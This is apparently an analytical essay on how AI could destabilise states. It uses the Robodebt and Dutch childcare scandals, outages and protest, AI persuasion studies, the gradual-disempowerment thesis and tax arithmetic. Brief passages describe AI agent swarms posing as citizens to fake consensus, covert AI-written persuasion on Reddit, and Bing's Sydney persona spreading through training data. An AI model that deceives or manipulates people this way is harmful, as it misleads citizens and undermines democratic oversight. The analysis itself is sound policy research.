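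When Human Services first raised the idea in 2014, lawyers at a separate department, Social Services, advised their department that averaging might not comply with the law. By January 2017 the media had run many stories about false debts and had reported a young man's suicide. The commission concluded that ministers should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead they defended it and attacked its critics. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials gave him an incomplete and misleading account of their legal advice. He reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then used his report to answer their critics.

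Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the cases of the people who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. In August 2018 outside lawyers gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it settled a case in the Federal Court.

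The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The cancelled debts alone slightly exceeded the A$1.7 billion it had expected to save through the original package of measures. The commission also found that welfare fraud was "miniscule" [sic], so any system that searched for it would face the low base rate shown in the last row of the table.

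Voters re-elected the governing coalition in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running. Labor won in 2022 after promising a royal commission into the scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called this a key election commitment. Robodebt was only one issue in that election, and there is no clear evidence that it decided the result. The commission criticised former prime minister Scott Morrison and recommended that the authorities consider civil and criminal proceedings against some people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt Commissioner recommends civil and criminal charges* (2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

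### What the scandals suggest about AI

Neither scandal is good evidence that AI makes worse decisions than people. Robodebt's central error was simple arithmetic, and officials had been warned about it before the scheme began. The Dutch office used machine learning to choose which applications to check, but people decided to reclaim a year's allowance over a missing signature. A fair repayment rule would have prevented much of the harm without any change to the model, while even a more accurate model would have caused serious harm under the existing rule.

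AI might have prevented some of the Australian errors. Human Services stopped investigating each mismatch to save on staff. An AI agent that could request payslips from employers and compare them fortnight by fortnight might have made proper checks affordable. However, the government would still have had to accept that many of its expected savings did not exist.

Automation let a small group of officials apply a bad policy to far more people than staff could have handled, and the policy moved the burden of proof to citizens. Integration makes both easier, because a benefits office with direct access to tax records can start a case without asking the claimant anything. It also makes blame harder to assign if one agency owns the records, another makes the decision and a private company supplies the model.

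Errors in an AI model may also be harder to expose than errors caused by averaging, which a lawyer could explain in a paragraph. A large model might misread one kind of employment contract and give each claimant a different, plausible reason for refusal. Somebody would have to compare thousands of files to find the common fault, and each claimant has only her own file.

Claimants can use AI too. Challenging a Robodebt decision took confidence and some understanding of the calculation, and an AI assistant could help people who lack either. But *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, warns that easily produced, well-written appeals and complaints could overwhelm the officials who have to read them. Activists did not need AI to flood local election offices with requests for records after the 2020 American election, and Maricopa County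 in Arizona had to move staff from election work to finding documents.

An agency overloaded with appeals might demand more complicated forms or charge for quick handling, which would exclude the people with the least time and money. It could use AI to sort the appeals, but sorting errors would then determine which appeals a human reads. People would still have a legal right to appeal, but many might not get a hearing in time to help them.

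### When power and water cuts lead to protest

People can organise more easily over a water outage, which their whole street notices, than over a false accusation, because a wrongly accused claimant may not know that thousands of others have the same problem.

Research on service failure and protest mostly concerns long-term shortages. *Social Inequality, State-centered Grievances, and Protest* (De Juan and Wegner, 2019) links protest in South Africa to unequal access to public services. It argues that people are more likely to protest about inequality when they hold the state responsible for it. This suggests that an outage in one poor district could cause more anger than a citywide outage of the same length, but the study did not test the effect of individual outages.

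The same kind of failure can have very different results. New York lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003, but widespread looting followed only in 1977, when the city was in a severe financial crisis. Three cases are too few to isolate the cause, but they show that a blackout alone is not enough to produce disorder.

In Madagascar in 2025, service failures helped start a crisis that removed the president. On 25 September, young protesters gathered in the capital, Antananarivo, to demonstrate against water and power cuts, which in some places lasted more than 12 hours a day. Security forces responded violently, and the United Nations reported at least 22 deaths within days, a figure the government disputed. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government on 29 September, but the protesters demanded that he leave too.

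On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite army unit, joined the demonstrators. Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power.

The outages helped trigger the protests, but people had much deeper grievances. Most people in Madagascar were poor, only about a third had electricity, and many protesters accused the elite of corruption. CAPSAT had also helped Rajoelina take power in 2009. Without its defection he might have stayed in power, as other presidents have during long power cuts. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (Johnson and Thyne, 2018) found that protests, especially near a capital, increase the risk of a coup. Soldiers may read such protests as a sign that the public would accept a change of leader.

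Madagascar's outages show that service failures can contribute to a political crisis in a state that many people already distrust. AI did not cause the outages, so they are not evidence of how often AI systems will fail. But people in such a state would probably have little patience with a government that blamed a week without water on a faulty AI model, especially if officials had promised that the model would improve the service.

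### Rumour during an outage

Outages also make it harder for a government to explain what is happening. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour about a subject depends on its importance multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. This rule of thumb implies that a government can suppress rumour about even a very important event by giving people clear information, but it needs a working channel to do so.

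When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, many people also lost mobile service, and some queued to buy battery radios. A fake news report claimed that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had blamed a Russian cyberattack. News organisations also reported that Portugal's grid operator had blamed a rare atmospheric phenomenon, but the operator denied saying so. The false stories caused confusion but no political breakdown, and power returned to nearly everyone by the next morning.

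The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) that people in disasters usually stay fairly calm and help each other. Popular accounts often exaggerate the likelihood of panic. A run on a scarce good is more plausible than panic, because people can cause one while acting sensibly. If a rumour spreads that card payments will be down for a week, withdrawing cash is a reasonable precaution. If enough people do so, the cash machines run out, even if the rumour was false.

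In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, as warnings spread through messages and social media. The bank had real losses, so rumour sped up the crisis but did not cause it. In early 2025, the British group Say No to Disinfo and the company Fenimore Harper showed British bank customers AI-generated false claims about a bank's safety. After seeing the claims, about a third said they were extremely likely to move their money. However, they were answering a survey, and many might have checked the claims before acting.

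Making false content is much cheaper than correcting it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe automated calls before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters and led to a multistate investigation. The magician who made the recording said he received $150 for it. To correct such a message, officials have to find it, trace its source and then reach the same people, which is especially hard if the network is down.

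An integrated AI system could make official silence more likely. If a government assistant such as Mira failed, people could lose both public services and their usual source of information about the failure. If it kept working but used outdated records, it might list a closed hospital as open.

### What AI persuasion can and cannot yet explain

Several experiments have found that AI can change opinions. In a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, giving the language model GPT-4 personal details about the people it debated raised the odds that they would agree with it by just over 80%. A 50% chance of agreement, for example, would rise to about 64%.

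*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) tested how conversations with chatbots affected voters' views in real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters about ten points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study of almost 77,000 people, found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

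These results are strong evidence that chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but the participants had agreed to talk to one. Most people worried about an outage have not, and they may ignore an unfamiliar account or ask a neighbour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that earlier fears about online "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show people only views they already hold, were overstated.

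Coordinated AI accounts might not need to persuade people one at a time. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns that groups of AI agents could pose as independent citizens and create a false impression of agreement. During an outage, for example, a hundred accounts could each claim to have seen soldiers guarding an empty reservoir, and a reader might believe them because there were so many. The article describes a plausible threat but does not measure an attack on a state.

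Field evidence is weaker. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich admitted secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum. Their draft reported that the AI changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters, but they decided not to publish it after a public outcry. Most of the covert influence campaigns that OpenAI described in its 2025 reports attracted little genuine engagement.

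Even suspicion of a coordinated campaign can disrupt politics. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated effort on TikTok to promote the surprise leader, Călin Georgescu. The country had to hold the election again in May 2025. But no reliable estimate exists of how many votes the TikTok accounts changed, and the role of AI remains unclear. So far, no study has shown that AI persuasion turned a service outage into an uprising or brought down a government.

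### Correcting an error before trust is lost

Errors are harder to correct after years of denial. About 69,000 people applied for compensation in the Dutch scandal, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each victim received at least €30,000, and the average was about €40,400, according to figures given to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* reports that the state has reserved €11.7 billion for the whole recovery operation.

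By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for compensation for further losses, such as a home or job, but only 3,300 had received it. One committee would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of some 9,000 parents, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), so the government asked those parents to choose a faster route.

In trying to correct the error, the government may also have compensated many parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, these payments would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had reportedly ignored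 internal warnings again, and genuine victims waited longer as a result. The ministry does not plan to reclaim the money.

Some families in the scandal also lost custody of their children, a harm that money cannot repair. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported that the government would not, for now, carry out a promised review of all the files on these removals. Hacker and colleagues include irreversible harm among the features of a systemic risk, and years away from one's parents are a clear example.

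Estonia acted much sooner when researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 national identity cards in 2017. The flaw could have let an attacker impersonate a cardholder. The government announced it in early September, weeks before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. It later blocked the affected digital certificates and let people renew them from home. About 32% of voters in those elections voted online, up from 21% at the previous local elections. The warning evidently did not destroy trust in the system, although no attacker was known to have exploited the flaw.

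In August 2020 Scotland's exam authority used a statistical method to adjust teachers' estimated grades after the pandemic had forced it to cancel exams. The method lowered about 125,000 grades, and pupils in poorer areas had their grades lowered more than others. Within a week of the results, the education secretary, John Swinney, apologised and restored the lowered grades. He survived a vote of no confidence, and his party gained a seat at the election the following May.

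Many other issues affected the election, so its result is only weak evidence that the apology preserved trust. The Scottish mistake was also unusually easy to notice and correct, because every pupil received a grade on the same day and the authority still had the teachers' estimates. A benefits agency that had spent years reclaiming money would have to admit a larger mistake and find the money to pay it back.

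## How replacing human labour weakens citizens' influence over the state

The Dutch, Australian and Scottish governments had to answer to voters, courts and journalists for their mistakes. Citizens also have less visible influence, because a state needs their work, taxes and sometimes military service. A government that ruins its workforce soon runs short of money. If AI did most of the work, governments would have less reason to look after people, even if no system failed and nobody attempted a coup.

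### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe two ways people keep an economy, a culture or a state working in their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because these institutions can't run without people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more for states, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

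People influence the economy by spending their wages, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP and labour's share of income at about 60%. If AI replaced most workers, their income would go to whoever owned the machines, and firms would have less reason to serve former workers. In the milder outcome, people live well on shares or state payments but have little say over what the economy produces. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable.

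Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations can speed this up. If students and firms think AI will take over accountancy within ten years, students have little reason to study it and firms have little reason to train them. The resulting shortage of accountants increases the need for automation.

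The cultural step, which concerns ideas, habits and art, is the most speculative part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on with little human involvement. One example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the reports became training data for later models. Models from other companies then behaved the same way after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mainly because people found it interesting, so it is weak evidence that culture could develop without them.

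This concern draws on the work of the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people partly because they depended on them for taxes and soldiers. Suppose a welder loses her job. Her government has a financial reason to pay for her retraining, because she will pay more tax once she finds work. If machines can do every job she could learn, the government would not recover that money through her taxes. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, and it could draft laws too complex for citizens to understand without its help.

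AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the rules and public attitudes that limit automation. They could then replace more workers and earn more, which would make further automation and lobbying harder to resist.

Remedies for lost wages can also leave citizens with less influence over the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a monthly income, people can still buy food, but they depend on the state for money. The state would then have leverage over its citizens, who would have lost their own economic leverage because the state no longer depends on them.

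Citizens could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. States could become less stable well before that if governments that needed people less also treated them worse and lost legitimacy. The argument is theoretical, and Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate of their own of how likely the process is or how fast it would happen.

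### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares states that live on AI revenue with rentier states, which get most of their money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Rentier states often do less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025) published a longer series of essays under the same title.

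A government can come to depend on a fairly small industry for its revenue. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided about half of the Chilean government's revenue but only 14% of GDP. AI companies could therefore become a state's main source of revenue long before AI did most of the country's work.

Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments captured profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of AI revenue may depend on whether governments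 or private companies collect it.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had universal suffrage more than half a century before companies struck oil there in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78% and saves much of the money in a public fund, under rules that parliament set. Strong institutions can evidently protect citizens from the effects of a windfall. But Norway still needs most of its people to work, and it still taxes their wages. Oil gave the government new revenue on top of those taxes, whereas AI that replaced labour would bring in new revenue while eliminating the wages that the government taxes. Norway's experience therefore can't show whether its institutions would survive the loss of those wages.

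Most countries would not receive a windfall from AI. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that profits could become so concentrated that the vast majority of countries should worry about their tax revenue. If a Philippine call centre replaces its staff with an American company's model, the Philippines loses the tax on their wages and much of the profit goes abroad. Its government would still need its people but would have less to spend on them, so the danger is more that the state loses capacity than that it loses interest in its citizens.

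Loudoun County in Virginia, which has many data centres, is a small real example of the windfall. Fortune (2026) reports that property tax from data centres helped the county lower residents' taxes in 2025. Residents still elect the people who run the county. A rentier state makes a similar exchange on a larger scale, taxing its citizens less and relying more on one industry.

### What happens to tax revenue

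Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, so its revenue is 18 + 6 = 24. If labour's share falls to 30, revenue drops to 9 + 10.5 = 19.5. Output then has to grow by about 23% (24 ÷ 19.5) to restore it. In general,

R = Y × (0.15 + 0.15L)

where R is revenue, Y is output and L is labour's share of output. The table compares growth with a higher tax on capital.

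| Case | Output | Tax on capital | Revenue | Share of revenue from labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour gets 60% | 100 | 15% | 24 | 75% |
| Labour gets 30% | 100 | 15% | 19.5 | 46% |
| Labour gets 30%, output grows | 123 | 15% | 24 | 46% |
| Labour gets 30%, capital tax rises | 100 | 21.4% | 24 | 38% |

Growth restores the budget but not workers' incomes. With output at 123, workers earn about 37 before tax, compared with 60 at the start. A higher tax on capital restores the budget without growth, but workers then provide only 38% of revenue. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why governments look after people, the tax rise would further weaken their reason to do so.

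The American government depends on labour even more than the one in the example. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, estimates that 84% of federal revenue comes from labour. It adds that very cheap AI could lower prices, which would make federal debt harder to repay because the amount owed would stay the same.

Models of less extreme change mostly find that AI would increase revenue, but by less than the growth might suggest. The Budget Lab at Yale modelled a boom in which American GDP grows by 3.3% a year and labour's share of income falls. Federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). That is about a tenth of the deficit officially forecast for that year. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*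 adds that the gain from rapid growth would be roughly half as large if more of the income went to capital. The Budget Lab's director, Martha Gimbel, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". Helping displaced workers would also cost money.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI could affect federal debt over 30 years. In the official projection, debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%. In one scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, and the gains go to the richest fifth of households as both wages and profits. Debt ends up 49 percentage points lower than projected. In another scenario, AI raises productivity growth by a full percentage point, but all the gains go to capital, which the paper assumes pays about 15% in tax. Debt is again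 49 points lower, because the lower tax rate cancels the benefit of the extra growth. If the same gains went to both wages and profits and the government taxed them at 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower.

Much of the improvement in such models comes from spending. When everyone's income rises in proportion, debt falls by 39 points, 30 of them because spending on pensions, health programmes and other public services grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that governments would let spending lag in this way, since governments have usually kept much of it roughly in line with GDP. If voters keep their influence, part of the projected saving will probably disappear.

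ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, doubts that the tax base is in danger. It built a simple model of how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue fell. It expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, so it advises governments not to redesign taxes around such a decline. In the example, if labour's share fell from 60% to 30% over ten years, output would have to grow by about 2.1% a year just to keep revenue from falling. That would leave no extra money for an ageing population or for people who had lost their jobs.

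A framework published by Brookings tests the tax system against a purely hypothetical case in which AI companies run themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. These companies would have little taxable profit, so even a higher tax on profits would raise little revenue.

### Employment in 2026

So far AI has not displaced workers on anything like that scale. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

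Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

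In a summary of these results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers say they cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT's release, and national surveys show smaller gaps.

The pattern is similar in Germany, where full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo*, while total employment in those occupations has grown by 1.8%. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026) also reports no general decline but a small and growing negative effect on younger workers. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations.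 Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

Other studies find little sign of harm even to the young. Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states and found that 30.3% of newly hired young people entered occupations with high AI use in 2025, up from 27.7% in 2019, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Hiring of young people slowed after 2022, but so did hiring of people aged 30 to 49.

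A Statistics Canada study, described in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, found that the monthly hiring rate for young people in Canada fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace them. If AI were the main cause of the decline, one would expect the opposite pattern.

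The studies may conflict less than they seem to. Eurofound studied people aged 15 to 29 and occupations where people use AI, while the main American result concerns a narrower age group and occupations where AI could do the tasks. An effect on recent graduates could disappear in the broader European average.

Total employment and wages matter more to citizens' influence over the state than the prospects of one age group. A government still depends heavily on its workers if their number is growing, but labour's share of income can fall even while employment rises. In American business, that share fell by several percentage points after 2000, well before generative AI. It has therefore been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and factors other than AI can reduce it.

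### How people have responded to automation

Research on earlier technology suggests that people who lose from automation use their political influence while they have it. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. Automation may already have pushed some voters out of exposed jobs, so the researchers estimated exposure from the jobs that similar people had held before employers adopted robots.

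Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 US presidential election in areas with more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot use had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many other small influences could also have decided the result.

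Technology can also increase support for the existing order. In Britain, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) found that workers who benefited from computers at work between 1997 and 2017 became more likely to vote and to support the party in government. The political effect of AI may therefore depend on how many people gain from it. These studies concern robots and ordinary computers, but language models mostly affect office workers, who may respond differently from factory workers.

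The best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause unrest comes from England in the early 1830s, when farm labourers rioted and smashed the threshing machines that had taken over their winter work. Caprettini and Voth (2020) found more riots in parishes that had the machines. They used differences in soil, which affected where farmers adopted the machines, to check that the machines were a cause. Riots were less common where labourers could find other work.

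Those labourers had no vote, but they influenced parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that areas exposed to the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, which helped bring about the Reform Act the following year. The act did not give the labourers the vote, and many did not get it until 1884. The labourers had some influence because the authorities found it hard to police riots across the countryside. Facial recognition, which appears to have reduced protest in China, could also weaken this kind of influence.

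### Influence that does not depend on work

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. This counts against the idea that governments look after only those whose labour they need. Dynan and colleagues attribute the political strength of American public pensions partly to a belief that retired people earned their pensions by working. People who never had a chance to work might get less sympathy.

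The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Germany suspended it in 2011, when they no longer needed mass armies, but neither took away the vote. Rights can therefore outlast one of the original reasons for them. However, both countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with states that no longer need citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

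If AI systems replaced human labour, citizens would lose much of the influence they have through work and spending. A strike helped to defeat the Kapp putsch in 1920, but it would have achieved little if machines had run the railways and power stations. A boycott works only if people have money to withhold. But a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a court can enforce the rights of somebody who pays no tax. Parties, churches and newspapers can also organise people who don't work, and such people may have more time for politics.

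Citizens who still have political influence can use it to change the tax system. In the example, the capital tax had to rise from 15% to about 21% to replace the lost revenue. Governments could also give people a share of AI companies' profits, and Dynan and colleagues discuss doing this through a public investment fund or shares in individual accounts. People with individual accounts would depend less on each year's budget than people who receive a monthly payment from the state. Such changes would probably be easier to pass while workers still have economic leverage, because the owners of AI companies will have more money to oppose them later.

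In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions through AI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Treating the breakdown as a tail risk is reasonable at present, because there is some evidence for the early steps of the argument but almost none for the later ones.

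| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms and governments give tasks to AI | Observed |
| Young people lose ground in exposed jobs | Observed in some countries, with the cause disputed |
| AI greatly reduces labour's share of income | Forecast |
| National governments live mainly on AI revenue | Forecast |
| Governments neglect people they no longer need | Argued from history and oil states |
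| The loss of influence becomes permanent | Argued only |

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process by, for example, measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A finance ministry could start by tracking the share of its revenue that comes from wages. In the tax example, that share fell from 75% to 46%, even when growth kept total revenue at 24.

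## What makes the channels reinforce each other and what contains them

A slow loss of citizens' influence and a sudden outage can each make the other worse. If a government has neglected people for ten years, fewer of them will believe what it says when an outage stops payments. Other channels can combine in similar ways, and a state that could survive any one of them might not survive several in the same month. However, most real crises run into something that stops them.

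### A hypothetical crisis in five steps

In the following invented example, a country's benefits office, tax authority, identity register and main payment system all use one supplier's model.

On Monday night the supplier sends out an update that misreads a common type of identity document, and all four bodies install it. For this to happen, the fault must get past the supplier's tests and reach every customer before anyone notices. A staged release, in which the supplier updates a few customers first and waits, would catch most faults that cause a crash. It might miss an update that wrongly rejects 3% of valid documents, because the rejections could pass for normal weekly variation.

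By Tuesday the register is rejecting thousands of honest people, and the payment system is holding their wages and benefits. The crisis gets this far only if each payment requires a new identity check. If the payment system could rely on last week's identity checks for a few days, some fraud would get through, but people could still buy food.

On Wednesday the supplier restores the old version of the model. By then the bad results have been entered in the shared records as suspected fraud, so staff have to clear each account by hand. The agencies need 1,200 people who can do this and have 200. They would normally borrow staff from each other, but the same update has hit all of them. The government could avoid most of this work by paying everyone last month's amount and correcting mistakes later, if it has the legal power to do so and a usable copy of last month's payments.

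At the weekend a rumour spreads that the state has run out of money, and people queue to withdraw cash. The rumour takes hold only if officials haven't explained the fault or people don't believe them. This is more likely because officials have switched off the government's AI assistant, which runs on the same model. A minister could probably calm many people by explaining the fault on the radio and giving a date for the next payment, unless the government has denied similar mistakes before.

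In the second week a rival state, which had nothing to do with the update, spreads the rumour further and moves troops towards a disputed border. This escalation requires an existing quarrel, a belief that the government is too distracted to respond, and enough time to act. Allies could deter the rival, and so could armed forces whose communications don't depend on the failed model. A quick recovery would also leave the rival less time.

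The steps can also feed back on each other. People who hear that the money has run out apply again, and their duplicate applications lengthen the backlog that started the rumour. Thapa and colleagues treat an organisation's ability to respond as especially important because a weak response can amplify every other risk in their framework.

### Why adding up separate risks misleads

Suppose an official gives each of the five conditions a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if the chance of each later condition rises to 60% once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or about 3.9%, which is 16 times as high. These figures are only illustrative.

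The official could give the same five figures in both cases. For example, the second condition might have a 60% chance if the first holds and a 17% chance if it doesn't, which still averages about 30%. Judging each condition more carefully by itself would not reveal the difference. The official would also have to estimate how likely each condition is once the others hold.

Because the probabilities multiply, a single good barrier can greatly reduce the overall risk. If the emergency payment rule cut the chance of the third condition from 60% to 10%, the chance of the whole sequence would fall from 3.9% to about 0.65%. Cutting the chance of any other step by the same proportion would have the same effect on the total. Stopping the crisis early is still better, because the first three steps have a 10.8% chance of happening together and would do serious harm even without any rumour or rival.

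In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that expected losses can be added even when failures are linked, provided the size of each loss stays the same. If two services each have a 10% chance a year of an outage that costs 100 million, the combined expected loss is 20 million a year, whether they fail together or at different times.

Adding up the separate expected losses gives the wrong total when one failure makes another more expensive. Suppose each service is the other's fallback, so that losing both costs 500 million instead of 200 million. The expected loss is 23 million if they fail independently and 50 million if they always fail together. Two auditors who examined one service each would report 10 million apiece, which together is less than half of the expected loss if the services always fail together.

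### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The CrowdStrike failure began much as the scenario does. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a mismatch between two parts of the company's security program. One part expected 21 inputs, and the other supplied 20. Nothing went wrong for months, because earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input. The July update required computers to check it, so they read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. The software that checked updates before release was also written as if there were 21 inputs.

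The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), an early estimate by the insurer Parametrix, covers only the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Average losses ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline, and insurance was likely to cover at most a fifth of the total.

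The best data on recovery come from American hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans and found failed services at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. About 58% of the services recovered within six hours, and about 8% were out for more than two days. More than a fifth of the failed services directly involved patients, such as access to health records and fetal monitoring. The scans could not show whether staff had found another way to do the work.

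By contrast, when a successful cyberattack forces hospitals onto their emergency procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. CrowdStrike's customers had no attacker working against them, and the company knew what it had changed. Across all customers, over 97% of its Windows sensors (its program on each computer) were back online within five days and about 99% within ten, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

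Timing probably helped limit the outage. The update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was just after midnight in New York, so office computers that staff had switched off for the night did not receive it.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was larger and faster. It began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 and affected regions with about 55 million people. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, found no single cause. Voltage rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

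Three groups of generators, mostly in south-western Spain, disconnected within 20 seconds. They had been supplying about 2,010 megawatts, equal to roughly 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Digital Substation reports Spain lost. Within another four seconds, the peninsula's main lines to France and Morocco also disconnected. As in the network model, a fairly small loss led to a sudden and complete collapse.

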